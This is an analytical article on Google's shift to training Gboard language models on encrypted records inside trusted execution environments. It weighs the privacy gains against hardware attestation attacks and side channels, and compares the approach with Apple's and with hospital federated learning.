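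Because all the data arrive before training starts, the program can also space out each phone's turns. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a phone could take part up to eight times on the old system, with turns as close as 561 rounds apart. On the new system, it took part at most three times, with turns at least 1,822 rounds apart. Google's noise method hides a phone's contribution better when its turns are far apart, so the new system needed 46% less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

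Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The limits on attacks in this table follow from the reported values of $\rho$.

| | Previous production model | Model trained in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget, $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | 12% | 5% |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

People typed about as fast with both models and corrected the models' suggestions about as often. Daly, Xiao and colleagues also claim that the new system is more accurate in general, but its only benefits in this test were privacy and speed. They tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

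The largest model they have trained this way has 10 million parameters, no more than the old system could handle (10 to 20 million). Moving the work off phones should eventually allow much larger models.

### Whether it is still federated learning

The 2019 definition of federated learning says that each client's raw data are "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". A system that uploads training records does not meet this definition, even if the records are encrypted.

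In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that doesn't mention location. A complete system should let clients control their data, which programs may use it, and how well those programs anonymize the results. It should also give users appropriate transparency and control. The paper also promotes the TEE design, so the definition fits Google's system partly because Google's researchers wrote it with such a system in mind.

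Requiring data to stay on the device does not limit what the server can learn. Sending a bag-of-words gradient counts as federated learning under the 2019 definition, even though the gradient reveals every word a person has typed. Much of the research on reconstructing training data exists because people assumed that keeping data on the device limited what the server could learn.

But requiring data to stay on the device has advantages that the new definition loses. The rule is easy to understand, and a researcher can partly check it by examining a phone's software and network traffic. It also limits the damage if the server's protections fail, because the server doesn't have the raw data.

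Google's system also falls short of parts of the new definition. The 2024 paper set goals for 2025 onwards, including a plain-language summary of each computation, detailed choices about which computations to join, and data that users could withdraw immediately or that would expire soon. Users can opt out of federated learning, which is on by default according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. But the phone's software, which Google writes, has most of the "control", and the keys expire according to a clock that Google supplies.

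The system does much better on anonymization and verification than its predecessors. Calling it "federated learning" is reasonable under the 2024 definition, but without an explanation the name would mislead anyone who remembers the 2017 promise. Daly and colleagues say the name has never been enough to describe a system's privacy.

### Trusting the chip

Phone owners no longer have to trust Google to add the noise, but they do have to trust Intel or AMD, whose chips provide the TEEs. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator don't collude. Eichner and colleagues argue that this arrangement spreads the risk, because privacy fails only if the chip's protections fail and someone at the operator exploits the failure.

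The argument is sound but incomplete, because the operator is also the party best placed to attack the chip. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their 2024 design because they need "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known remedy. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built such an attack from $159 worth of parts and published the plans.

Their device sits between the processor and a memory module and silently discards some of what the processor writes, so the processor then reads old encrypted data as if they were current. An attacker needs brief physical access to install the device, plus control of the server's system software. The researchers used it to forge attestation on Intel's TEEs, so that a program of the attacker's choice passed as a trusted one. If a key service like Google's accepted the forged report, it would release the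 decryption keys to the attacker's program.

AMD's chips had a similar problem. An ETH Zurich team forged attestation reports with an attack called Mior, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker must control the server's basic firmware and a device such as a graphics card, but doesn't need to tamper with the memory hardware. AMD has released a fix for the chip's own firmware and planned to send server makers a further update in December 2026. Google's system relies on both companies' TEEs, and researchers defeated attestation on both in a single year.

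Attestation can also fail without a faulty chip. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the user noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems, but does not mention Google's systems.

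De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker can reach a server through dishonest data-centre staff, tampering during delivery or access compelled by law enforcement. Compelled access weakens one of the strongest arguments for federated learning, that a court can't make a company hand over messages it never had. With the new system, the company has the encrypted messages on machines it controls.

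### Side channels

An operator may learn something about the data without decrypting them, through side channels. These are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or how much memory it uses. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, March 2026) described six side channels in Google's platform.

An encrypted message can leak information through its length. Suppose a program counts which apps people use on which kind of phone, and the operator adds fake users who all report one of five apps, including Reddit, on Android. The program's table then has five rows. If the one real user reports Reddit on Android, an existing count goes up and the encrypted message is 190 bytes long. If the user reports Reddit on an iPhone, the table needs another row and the message grows to 217 bytes, so the operator can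 tell the two reports apart without decrypting anything.

Google's researchers fixed this by adding a random amount of padding, chosen so that the length satisfies DP. They proposed a similar fix for memory use, which jumps when a growing table needs more space. They left the other four channels to future research: the timing of messages, and the patterns in which a program reads data, reads its own code and changes data in memory. On AMD's chips, the same value in the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result, so the operator can see when a value changes.

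This work covers programs that add up numbers by group, but training a model could leak in similar ways. An operator who could see exactly which word embeddings a language model looked up might learn what someone had typed, much as a server can from the nonzero rows of a gradient.

The published ε covers only the results the program releases, so it doesn't limit any of these leaks. Google's system is not unusual in this. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) finds that most systems built on such hardware exclude side channels of this kind from the attacks they promise to resist. That leaves the problem to application developers, who lack practical tools for measuring it.

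### Records or updates

The table compares what happens when different parts of the old and new systems fail.

| What goes wrong | Updates with secure aggregation and noise from the server | Encrypted records in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator saves everything it receives | It has exact sums of updates | It has records it can't decrypt |
| The operator leaves out the noise | Outsiders can't tell | Outsiders can see this in the published program |
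| The operator invents all the other clients | It can obtain one phone's update | The noise still protects that phone |
| Someone defeats the TEEs | No effect | They may obtain people's records |

The new system is better in the first three cases, which need no special hardware and are probably more likely. It is worse in the last case, because a successful attacker could get the exact text from millions of phones without reconstructing anything. The difference is smaller for a keyboard than it would be for photographs, since an update to a language model can already reveal which words a person typed. But after many training steps, recovering whole sentences from an update is much harder than reading them in a decrypted file.

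Verifiable privacy doesn't require uploading records. Google could have had most of the verification with the version of the design that Eichner and colleagues described for phones in 2024, in which each phone computed its own update and encrypted it for a TEE. Breaking the TEE would then have exposed updates, not records. Meta's Papaya system also computes gradients on phones and combines them in TEEs, though Eichner and colleagues say outsiders can't verify it. Google chose to upload records for efficiency and better scheduling. When training happens on phones, each phone must be online and free when its turn comes, and most of Google's gains came from removing that requirement.

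In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2026) of LY Corporation propose trusting less hardware and less code. A small, short-lived TEE module produces proofs of what the server has done, and some of the participating phones check them. Takagi and Hasegawa warn that a straightforward use of TEEs can allow forking attacks, in which an operator runs several copies of a program and each behaves as if it were the only one. Google's key service is also meant to prevent these attacks, but it needs a permanent cluster of TEEs.

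Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with cryptographic protocols such as secure aggregation, so that a faulty chip alone would not expose anyone. Until a system does this, encrypted uploads are the better choice for people who mainly fear that a company will quietly break its promises in software, and updates are better for those who mainly fear that it will tamper with its own servers.

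### What Apple and hospitals do

Apple has trained models on people's devices for Siri's speech recognition and for its keyboard. According to Eichner and colleagues, Apple's system encrypts updates with new keys in each round, combines them in memory and applies DP, but Apple has not published the code for the devices or the servers. Apple does send personal data to protected servers to run models, rather than to train them. Its Private Cloud Compute uses large models to handle requests that are too demanding for a phone.

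*Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes how hospitals mostly still exchange model updates and keep their records. Some instead use trusted research environments, where approved researchers analyse data inside a controlled system and can almost never take the data out. In the Federated European Genome-phenome Archive, each institution stores its own data. A person or committee decides each time whether records should move, and once an analysis is approved, the institution transfers only the relevant part to a secure computing environment.

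Eichner and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also pool their records in a TEE. This would let them use central DP without trusting one another or a central operator. For 21 hospitals of equal size, the noise in an average would be about 4.6 times smaller than if each hospital added its own. But distributed DP could achieve much of this improvement without moving any records.

Hospitals have less to gain from the change than Google did. Their computers are usually online, and a consortium of 21 doesn't leave three quarters of its members without a turn. Hospitals also often federate because the law or a contract requires them to keep custody of their records, and sending encrypted records might not satisfy that requirement.
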